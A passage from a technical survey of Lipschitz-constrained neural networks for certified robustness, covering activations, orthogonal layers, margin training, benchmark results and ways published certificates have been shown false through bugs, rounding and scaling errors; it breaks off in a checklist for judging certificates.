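The proof tracks the slope of a function along a line. Let I be the sum of the sizes of all its changes in slope, plus the absolute values of its slopes at the far left and far right. A straight line of slope 1 has I = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU to it gives slopes of 0 and then 1, so I = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. ReLU never increases I, and the I of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their I values multiplied by the absolute weights. The ℓ∞ norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, so each layer multiplies the largest I by at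 most its norm. A network whose layer norms multiply to k therefore has I ≤ 2k. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, so I = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and k must be at least 2.

More bends widen the gap. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten bends has I = 20 + 2 = 22, so its layer product is at least 11, although its constant stays 1. A certificate based on the product would have at most one eleventh of the radius that the true constant gives.

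Huster and colleagues extend the limit to ℓ2 by stating that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its ℓ∞ norm. This is false. A column with the two entries 1 and 1 has ℓ∞ norm 1 and spectral norm √2. With one hidden layer, the limit of 2 does hold in ℓ2. The units that are on at the far right must have slopes adding up to 1, and those on at the far left must have slopes adding up to −1, so the absolute slopes add up to at least 2. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the layer product is at least that sum. But a second hidden layer can do better. With u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x),

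|x| = ⅓ReLU(u − v/2) + ⅔ReLU(u + v) + ⅓ReLU(v − u/2)

The spectral norms of the three weight matrices are √2, 3/2 and √(2/3), and their product is √3, or about 1.73.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) shows that when a plain ReLU network computes |x|, the product of its layers' ℓ2 norms is above 1, however many layers it has. If no layer has a norm above 1 and the score has slope 1 almost everywhere, every layer must pass the gradient back at its full length. A ReLU that is off sets its entry of the gradient to zero, which shortens the gradient unless the entry was already zero. So every unit that affects the output has to stay on, and the network is linear.

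The same conflict appears in trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers whose layers limited the Lipschitz constant to 10. The steepest slope they saw in the ReLU network on the training data was closer to 8. Under the tightest limits they tried, about 10% of the ReLU network's units were active for every training image and so acted linearly.

### Activations that keep the gradient's length

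GroupSort avoids this loss by sorting small groups of values instead of setting some of them to zero. On each piece, sorting only reorders the entries, so the gradient keeps its length. MaxMin, which sorts pairs, can represent |x| with a layer product of exactly 1. The first layer turns x into the pair x/√2 and −x/√2. MaxMin puts the larger one first, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2 to get |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1.

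Anil and colleagues show that, under ℓ2 norm limits, networks with MaxMin and networks with absolute values can represent the same functions. Absolute values also remove the slack from the small classifier. Its score, ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3, can be written as

f(x) = 3x1 + ½|3x1 + 4x2| − ½|3x1 − 4x2| − 3

Let the first layer compute 3√2·x1, 3x1 + 4x2 and 3x1 − 4x2. This layer maps a step (a, b) to a vector of squared length 36a² + 32b², so its spectral norm is 6. The network then takes the absolute values of the second and third entries and adds all three with weights (1/√2, ½, −½), a vector of length 1. The product of the layer norms is therefore 6, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. The ReLU version of the same function has a product of 8, so using absolute values instead raises the certified radius at (2, 0) from 0.375 to 0.5.

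How much can such networks represent in general? On a bounded set of inputs, Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz score as closely as one likes, provided that the limits on the layers after the first use the ℓ∞ norm. They rely on a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, which requires two things of a family of 1-Lipschitz functions:

- For any two inputs, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between them, some function in the family takes those values there.
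- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the family also belong to it.

A linear score meets the first requirement. Running the networks for two scores side by side and sorting their outputs with MaxMin meets the second. With spectral norms, this step can fail because both networks take the same input, and stacking their first matrices can give a norm of up to √2. The 2019 paper left the ℓ2 case open.

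Sorting still worked better in ℓ2 experiments. In one task, networks had to approximate a cone of slope 1, and a 1-Lipschitz function could score at most 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87, and networks that sort each whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.60 and MaxMin networks 0.95.

### Residual ReLU layers

ReLU itself does not have to be given up. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers that subtract a ReLU term from their own input:

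Φ(x) = x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), where 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

Adding the constants of the two terms gives a bound of up to 3, but the true constant is at most 1. On each piece, the gradient matrix is I − τWᵀDW, where D is diagonal with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of the gradient matrix therefore lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by this matrix never lengthens a vector.

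With a single unit, a weight vector of length 1 and τ = 2, the layer folds the input space along the boundary where the unit switches on. Points where the unit is off stay in place, and points where it is on move to their mirror images across the boundary. Like folding a sheet of paper, this never moves two points farther apart. For one input, x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so a single fold gives the function that plain ReLU layers have difficulty representing. For two inputs, folding along the diagonal turns (x, y) into the larger value followed by the smaller, which is MaxMin.

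Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear score exactly and, on a bounded set, approximate every other 1-Lipschitz score in ℓ2. This theorem does not limit the norm of the network's first matrix, so the layer product may not certify that the function is 1-Lipschitz. In their second theorem, norm-limited linear maps between the residual blocks remove this problem, and each layer needs only a fixed number of units. They also extend the first theorem to functions with several outputs, though Brau and colleagues still describe the general case as unknown.

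### Orthogonal layers

Even with the right activation, the layer product overestimates the Lipschitz constant if the weight matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, because it combines stretches that never occur together. An orthogonal matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. If every hidden layer is an orthogonal matrix followed by MaxMin, then the gradient of a score on any piece is the last layer's weight vector multiplied by orthogonal matrices and reorderings, so it has the same length on every piece. The layer product then equals the score's Lipschitz constant, and a local constant would be no smaller.

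Requiring every singular value of each weight matrix to equal 1 is less restrictive than one might expect. Anil and colleagues prove that if a score has slope 1 almost everywhere and all its layers have norms of at most 1, one can replace each weight matrix with one that meets this requirement without changing the function.

An ordinary training step changes every entry of a matrix separately and destroys orthogonality. One remedy is to train a different, unrestricted matrix θ and compute the orthogonal one from it. First subtract the transpose to get A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then take the matrix exponential:

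exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Since Aᵀ = −A, transposing the series for exp(A) replaces A with −A in every term, so exp(A)ᵀ = exp(−A). A and −A commute, so exp(−A)·exp(A) = exp(0) = I. Therefore exp(A) is orthogonal for every θ, and training can adjust θ freely. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and exp(A) rotates the plane by t radians.

Software can sum only finitely many terms of the series. With t = 0.5, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.0078. Over 32 such layers the factors multiply to 1.28, so a certified radius computed with a constant of 1 would be 28% too large.

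The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix A into an orthogonal one, using a matrix inverse instead of an infinite series. Trockman and Kolter used it for convolutional layers in 2021, applying it to the small matrix for each frequency of the image.

### Three ways to enforce the limit

Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the training objective, the formula for the weights, or the optimiser.

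Parseval networks, an early example of the first kind, add a penalty proportional to the squared entries of WᵀW − I. A gradient step on this penalty changes each singular value σ of W to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), where β sets the strength. With β = ½, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three steps. In practice the penalty has to be much weaker, and with β = 0.0003, a common choice according to Anil and colleagues, one step raises 0.5 only to 0.5001. The classification objective also changes the weights, so the matrices end up only roughly orthogonal. A certificate for such a network has to use the measured norms of its layers.

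The second kind, parameterization, includes the exponential and the Cayley transform. Anil and colleagues instead run the β = ½ iteration inside the network, for two or three rounds at each training step and at least 15 at the end. Every parameterization adds work to each training step, because the software must compute the map and its gradient. After training, one can usually store the resulting matrices and skip the map. The exponential for convolutions is an exception, because the network must recompute it for every input.

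Parameterizations that take less computation guarantee only that the norm is at most 1. Spectral normalization divides a matrix by its largest singular value, but the other singular values can remain small. Anil and colleagues measured how large a difference 1-Lipschitz networks could achieve between their average outputs on real and generated digits. MaxMin networks reached 1.36 with spectral normalization and 2.16 with orthonormal matrices. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) shrink each column of a matrix according to how much it overlaps with the others. The columns of the small classifier's first matrix, (3, −3) and (4, 4), are perpendicular, so this rescaling makes the matrix exactly orthogonal.

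The third kind starts from an orthogonal matrix W and makes every update a small rotation. If G is the training gradient and S is the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, the new matrix is W·exp(−ηS) for a small step size η. Both factors are orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal after every update.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made this approach fast enough for networks with billions of parameters. The updates to a large network are small, so the identity plus the next two to four terms of the series usually approximate the matrix exponential well enough. Small errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Leaving out this step lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

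Brau and colleagues know of no such optimiser that works directly on convolution filters. LipNeXt avoids convolutions and instead shifts some of the channels by one pixel in each direction, which preserves length because it only moves values around. Hu and colleagues justify using shifts with a theorem that a filter on a single channel, wrapped around at the image's edges, preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds for filters much smaller than the image. Such a filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself, so when a shift leaves only the outermost weights overlapping, their product must be zero. As stated, however, the theorem is false for filters as wide as the image. For example, the weights ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ on a ring of three pixels preserve length.

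Attention, the usual way to combine distant parts of an input in large models, must be modified before it can be used here. It multiplies the input by functions of that same input, and its slope grows without limit as the input grows.

### Training for margin

A network with constant 1 can still have tiny margins, because the usual training objective stops pushing once the predictions are confidently correct. GloRo, the method introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, adds an extra class that means "not certified". If y is the class with the highest score and L is the constant of the score vector, the extra score for a target radius ε is

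F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ y of F_j(x) + √2 · L · ε

The extra class's score is the highest score a competing class could have if a perturbation of size ε reduced the margin as much as L allows and the whole change were added to the competing class's score. The extra class scores highest when the margin is smaller than √2 · L · ε, which is when the certificate fails. Training treats the extra class as one more wrong answer.

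The small classifier can be written with scores f/2 and −f/2, for which √2 · L = 6. At (2, 0) the scores are 1.5 and −1.5. With ε = 0.3, the extra score is −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3, so the positive class still has the highest score and the input is certified. With ε = 0.6, the extra score is 2.1, so "not certified" has the highest score. Without the extra class, softmax gives the positive class a probability of 95%, and training would change the classifier little. With the extra class and ε = 0.6, the probability is 35%, so training continues to push toward a wider margin.

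If L is a layer product that changes during training, the same objective also pushes L down. Kuang and colleagues point out that the product in GloRo's networks became tight under this pressure. They attribute this to overparameterization, since a network with spare parameters can often lower its layer product while computing almost the same function. (Researchers later found errors in GloRo's certification software, which are a separate matter from the training method.)

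Other losses divide the training effort among examples differently. A hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches √2 · L · ε and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the required gap to the closest rival class for each example. The logit-annealing loss of BRONet, an orthogonal network from 2025, puts less weight on examples that already have a large margin, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

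### Results on images

The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for classifiers trained without extra images. The last three columns show certified robust accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
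| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by almost 12 percentage points in five years. That radius is still small, covering a change of nearly 36 brightness levels to one of an image's 3,072 values, or about 0.65 levels to all of them. The networks' ranking depends on the radius. At 108/255, the AOL network has the highest certified robust accuracy of the five, despite having the lowest ordinary accuracy.

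Making LipNeXt four times larger raised its accuracy but lowered its certified robust accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting, whereas Huster and colleagues saw underfitting in 2018. Networks can now represent more complex functions than they can learn from 50,000 training images.

Hu and colleagues added training images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255. A version with 512 million parameters reached 81.7%, with an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%. With such images, seven other methods with 59 to 83 million parameters all scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. One of them, the Cayley transform, scored 77.7%, compared with 61.4% for the 2021 network. The choice among these constructions now seems to matter less than the data, the size of the network and the rest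 of its design.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of data by training on fractions of a dataset, with more passes over smaller fractions to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at 36/255. At that rate, ten times as many images would add about 17 points. The gains cannot continue indefinitely, and they shrank on handwritten digits, where accuracy is already high. Prach and Lampert also found that convolutions, which help a great deal in ordinary image classification, gave robust classifiers little advantage.

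ImageNet, with its larger photographs and many more classes, is much harder.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but it beats the BRONet trained with them by only 0.5 points, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model with two billion parameters, which reached 22.4% certified robust accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million. In smaller tests with 400 of the classes, widening the layers from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the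 number of layers from 8 to 64 raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave no further gain.

A known constant also makes it possible to certify many predictions at once, such as the labels a network gives to every pixel of a street scene. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use the fact that a perturbation of size ε moves the whole vector of scores by at most Lε, so an attacker has to divide this movement among the pixels. If three pixels have certified radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.5 can change at most two of them, because 0.3² + 0.4² already equals 0.5². Their method certifies an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds.

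### Leaving piecewise linearity behind

LipNeXt has a piecewise-linear activation, but the network as a whole is not strictly piecewise-linear. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, the same combination that made the small classifier's layer product exact. Before the final classification, however, a pooling step replaces each channel with the Euclidean length of its values across the image, √(z₁² + z₂² + …). The graph of this function is a round cone, so its gradient changes direction continuously and there are no longer finitely many slopes to compare. The certificate remains valid because it needs only the margin and a bound on the constant, and the pooling step never increases the distance between two inputs.

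Kuang and colleagues replace piecewise-linear activations with a quadrature activation, which maps each value z to the pair λcos(z/λ) and λsin(z/λ), where λ is a positive trainable number. The pair is a point on a circle of radius λ, and a small change in z moves the point the same distance along the circle. The activation therefore preserves the length of small changes at every z, and no unit can go dead as a ReLU can.

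The layer product ignores biases, so it can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero for every x, but as a sum of two units with biases it has a layer product of 2. Since w·sin(x + b) equals w·sin(b)·cos(x) + w·cos(b)·sin(x), we can absorb the biases into the weights on cos(x) and sin(x). In this example, both weights are zero after the two units are added, so the layer product is zero too.

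To hold the product near a target, they add it to the training objective, multiplied by a penalty weight μ. From time to time they multiply μ by the ratio of the current product to the target, so μ doubles if the product is twice the target.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. It had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits, and a residual ReLU design of the kind Murari and colleagues study had the lowest at the three tightest. Ordinary ReLU networks trained with the same penalty had a higher loss than the method at every limit. It was about 6 times as high at a limit of 10, about 12 times at 27.8 and 1.8 times at 100, so the activation helped most at intermediate limits. With the constant fixed, a lower loss generally means larger margins on the training images. But digits are an easy test, and accuracy on new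 images was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. Certified robust accuracy on harder images, such as those in CIFAR-10, would be a better test of whether the larger training margins carry over to new inputs.

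## How a certificate can fall short or be wrong

A certified radius can be smaller or larger than the true distance to the decision boundary. A radius that is too small still gives a valid guarantee but understates the classifier's robustness, while one that is too large gives a false guarantee. The radius can be too small even when the exact Lipschitz constant is known, as it is for a network of orthogonal layers. Radii that are too large come from rounding, software bugs, unfinished computations and confusion over units.

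### Corners in the decision boundary

The score f(x) = min(x1, …, xd) is positive only where every input value is positive. On each piece, f equals one of the input values, so every gradient has length 1 and L = 1. The local Lipschitz constant is also 1 everywhere. A MaxMin network can compute f with layers whose Lipschitz constants multiply to 1, so the product bound equals L exactly.

When every input value is −t, the score is −t and the certified ℓ2 radius is t. But raising the score to zero requires raising every value by t, a move of length √d · t. For an image of a handwritten digit with d = 784 pixels, the true distance is 28 times the certified radius.

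The loss occurs only for ℓ2 perturbations on the negative side. On the positive side, the certificate is exact because lowering the smallest value to zero takes a perturbation of length f(x). For ℓ∞ perturbations, it is exact on both sides because raising every value by t is a perturbation of ℓ∞ size t.

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, explains why a Lipschitz certificate misses some inputs that are robust at radius ε. The certified region ends where |f| = Lε, and for a piecewise-linear score f this level set consists of flat faces. But around a corner of the decision boundary, the points at distance exactly ε form part of a circle or sphere, so the two sets cannot coincide. Leino proves that exact local constants can't certify all of the robust inputs either.

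The small classifier f(x) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3 has a corner of this kind at (½, ⅜), the boundary point nearest to the origin. The straight path from the origin to this corner follows the border between the right and top wedges, whose gradients have lengths 5 and 6. The path runs at an angle to both gradients, so the score rises by only 4.8 per unit of distance. The certified radius at the origin is 0.5, while the distance to the corner is 0.625.

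Leino also estimates how the loss grows with dimension. Suppose d perpendicular walls meet at a corner, as they do for the minimum function, and take the cube of side ε where all the values lie between −ε and 0. The score is above −ε throughout the cube's interior, so the certificate fails there at radius ε. Only the inputs within ε of the corner are truly non-robust, and they fill a fraction

π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

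of the cube, where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. This is about 79% for d = 2 but only 0.25% for d = 10. In ten dimensions, nearly all the uncertified inputs in the cube are therefore robust.

Real inputs do not fill such a cube evenly, and d is the number of walls that meet at the corner, which may be far smaller than the number of input values. Leino does not measure how many test images lie opposite sharp corners in trained networks. In the experiments, networks with too few units tended to learn a blunter corner, so part of the problem may appear as lower accuracy instead of uncertified inputs.

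### A score that equals the distance

Lipschitz certificates can be exact if the score is allowed to curve. Leino proves that for any classifier with Lipschitz scores, there is another Lipschitz score with the same decision boundary whose certificates equal the true distances to that boundary. With two classes, the new score at x is the distance from x to the boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other.

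The margin is then the true distance, so the remaining step is to show that the constant is at most 1. If two inputs x and y are on the same side of the boundary, let a be the boundary point nearest to y. The distance from x to a is at most ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − a‖, so the two scores differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If x and y are on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary at some point a. The scores then differ by at most ‖x − a‖ + ‖a − y‖, which equals ‖x − y‖ because a lies on the segment.

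For the minimum function, the new score is −√(x1² + … + xd²) where every coordinate is negative, which gives the correct distance of √d · t at −t(1, …, 1). The theorem shows that such a score exists, but not how to train a network to compute it.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, call such models signed distance classifiers and try to build one. Their network combines orthogonal layers with activations such as the absolute value, so that the difference between any two scores has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. They prove that a score with this property equals the signed distance near its boundary if it is smooth there. Without smoothness, this can fail. For example, the minimum function has a gradient of length 1 on every piece, but its certificate can be too small by a factor of √d at inputs arbitrarily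 close to the corner. A piecewise-linear network of this design can therefore approximate a signed distance but still certify too small a radius near corners.

### Rounding off the corners

A piecewise-linear score can approximate a curved one if it has enough pieces. Adding one formula to the minimum gives

min(x1, …, xd, (x1 + … + xd)/√d)

which has the same decision boundary and the same constant of 1. At −t(1, …, 1) the new formula has the value −√d · t, so the certificate is exact there. Inputs in other directions from the corner need formulas of their own.

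Leino used a two-input problem to test how much capacity this takes. The ideal boundary has a right-angled corner, and every example lies at least ε from it. A MaxMin network with two hidden units can represent this boundary but can't certify all the examples. A trained network with 20 hidden units certified more of them, and one with 200 certified nearly all. Leino adds that training rounds the level sets only near training examples, so a robust test image near some other corner may still not be certified.

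The factor of 100 comes from a single toy problem and may include extra units that only made training easier. In theory, five formulas can bring the certificate within 2% of the true distance for two inputs. The score is the smallest value of x1·cos φ + x2·sin φ for φ = 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°. A deep network can apply the same idea to pairs of inputs, then to pairs of the results, and so on. For 784 inputs this takes ten rounds, and nine formulas per pair bring the certificate within 5% of the true distance. A deep network can therefore round a corner with fairly few units, but it is unclear whether training would find such a solution.

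Leino's preferred remedy is a smooth activation that also preserves the gradient's length. The quadrature activation of Kuang and colleagues has both properties, and the pooling step in LipNeXt also allows curved level sets. Many other design choices affect LipNeXt's certified accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the curvature helps.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with curved level sets. It classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common class. If the top two classes have probabilities p and q under this noise, the certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has a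 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier. But sampling only estimates p and q, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, and greater confidence requires more runs of the network for every input. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier. In 2023, Leino judged that smoothing clearly beat deterministic methods on certified accuracy, and suggested that its curved level sets might be one reason.

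### Measuring the shortfall

The true distance to the boundary lies between the certified radius and the length of the shortest successful attack found. For the small classifier at (2, 0), the certified radius is 0.5 and the attack shown earlier has length about 0.64, so the certified radius is at least 78% of the true distance.

A complete verifier can narrow this range because it either proves robustness at a given radius or returns a counterexample. It would prove robustness at 0.57 and find a counterexample at 0.605, leaving only the range between them. Each call halves the range, but complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so this works only for small networks or a few inputs.

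One can bracket the robust fraction of a whole test set in the same way. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 95.74% of 10,000 handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, whether or not the network classified them correctly. Several standard attacks within that radius left the predictions unchanged on 97.46%, so at most 1.72% of the digits are robust but uncertified. This network had been trained for large certified radii. With an ordinary network, the gap between the two percentages is usually much wider, and one cannot tell from a wide gap whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak.

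### Constants that come out too small

Power iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below, so stopping it too early makes certified radii too large.

Underestimating a layer's norm is most dangerous in networks whose layer product is tight. In the version of the small classifier with absolute values in place of ReLUs, the first layer has a spectral norm of exactly 6 and the last layer has a norm of 1. Starting from equal coordinates, power iteration gives 5.92 for the first layer after five rounds. At the input (1, 3) the score is 3, so this estimate gives a radius of 0.507. But lowering x1 by 0.505, which is within that radius, changes the score to −0.03, so the certificate is false. In the ReLU version, an error of this size would not invalidate the certificate, because the layer product of 8 is well above the true constant of 6.

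More rounds usually fix the problem, but if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most, power iteration in exact arithmetic never finds that direction. In this example, starting from (0, 1) gives √32, or about 5.66, after any number of rounds. Gram iteration avoids both problems because every round gives an upper bound.

Optimisation solvers can also return upper bounds that are lower than the true Lipschitz constant, as LipSDP did in two of Splittgerber's tests. Sampling gradients can quickly catch some of these errors without computing the exact constant, since a valid bound can't be lower than any slope the network has. On the smaller wine network, less than three seconds of sampling found a slope above LipSDP's bound of 1.30. If sampling finds no violation, the bound may still be wrong. A stronger check is to verify that the solver's multipliers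 satisfy the matrix condition behind the bound, with rounding errors accounted for.

### Three flaws in a working certifier

Tobler and colleagues examined the published software for GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class. They found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

One flaw was in its power iteration, which rescales a vector after each round by dividing it by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, the software first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. If the length is much smaller than 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector is far too short, and the estimated norm is too low.

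To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.45%. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the classifier was as fragile as before, but the software's estimate of its constant became tiny. The software then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could publish such a network online, and anyone who checked it with this software would believe the false figure.

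The software also mishandled ties. When computing the score of the "not certified" class, it should have left out only the predicted class, but it left out every class tied for the highest score. If all the scores were equal, no class was left to compare, and the software certified the input at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, where the true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for three image classifiers.

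The remaining flaw came from limited numerical precision. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest the number format can represent at full precision, the software computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it certified every input.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification. The program computes the norm by Gram iteration, using exact fractions. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts matrix entries to 16 decimal places. It then adds a bound on the resulting error and rounds square roots up, so the computed norm is never too low.

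| Data | Hidden units | Accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified robust accuracy | Loss compared with GloRo's software | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.40% | 0.01 points | 17 min |
| Clothing | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points | about 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points | 19 h |

The program computes the constants once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. Sound arithmetic reduces certified accuracy only slightly on these networks. But the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its CIFAR-10 network is much less accurate than the best certifiable ones. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's software good enough for training, where an occasional underestimate does no lasting damage, but recommend a verified program for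 the final certificates.

### Rounding in the network itself

Even a correctly computed constant applies to an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after almost every operation.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding can make a certified radius wrong even for a linear classifier, where the exact formula, |w · x + b|/‖w‖, is known. Their attack moves the input along the normal to the edge of the computed radius, then searches many nearby floating-point values for one that changes the class. It succeeded on up to 23% of handwritten digits for linear support vector machines, and on up to 15% for a neural network whose radii came from another kind of verifier. These figures count a perturbation as within the radius if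 its length, as computed by ordinary software, is within the radius. With a rigorous upper bound on the length, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

Most such violations are far too small to matter in practice. Jin and colleagues show that no fixed reduction in the radius is enough to prevent them in every model, because the error depends on the number of inputs and operations. In some of their cases, even subtracting 0.1 failed. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the limits outwards. Dividing the lower limit of the margin by the upper limit of the constant then gives a safe radius, if the margin's limits also account for rounding in the network's own calculations.

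Murray found that the Dafny program also issued false certificates, because its proof assumes that the network calculates exactly. For normally trained networks in the common 32-bit format, these occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search found no adversarial example for any certified test image.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the units' outputs before the output layer cancels the bias. The program's bound on the Lipschitz constant does not depend on biases, so it did not change. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the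 program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an adversarial example within the radius. Using the same method, Murray refuted 204 certificates on the clothing data and 370, or 7.9%, on CIFAR-10.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem. Rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead adds two error terms to the usual condition:

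computed margin > L · ε + E₁ + E₂

Here L is the exact network's Lipschitz constant for the gap between the two scores. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. Subtracting E₁ from the computed margin gives a lower bound on the exact margin at the original input. Also subtracting L · ε gives a lower bound on the exact margin at every input within ε, and then subtracting E₂ gives a lower bound on the margin the network will compute at those inputs.

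This check still takes milliseconds per input, and it rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It reduced certified robust accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network with a 64-bit version before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it has not been proved correct. For 16-bit networks, the error bounds were too large for useful certificates. Low precision is therefore a concern for large networks such as LipNeXt, which uses it to make training more efficient, according to Brau and colleagues.

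### Forgotten scaling

A certificate can be calculated correctly but apply to the scaled input instead of the original image. Many image classifiers subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. Subtraction does not affect distances, but dividing by 0.25 makes every change four times as large. The Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels is therefore four times that of the layers alone, and a radius of 0.5 for the scaled input guarantees only 0.125 for the original image. If the colour channels have different divisors, multiplying the scaled radius by the smallest divisor gives a safe radius for the original image.

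Other preparation steps can also change the certified radius. For example, doubling an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the ℓ2 norm of any change, so the certified radius for the original image is half the radius for the enlarged one.

### How to judge a published certificate

The following checks start with those that need only the published description.

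1. Identify the norm and the units. Find out whether the radius applies to pixels from 0 to 1, pixels from 0 to 255 or scaled inputs, and convert it to the form in which an attacker would supply the image. A radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale is less than one brightness level in a single pixel.

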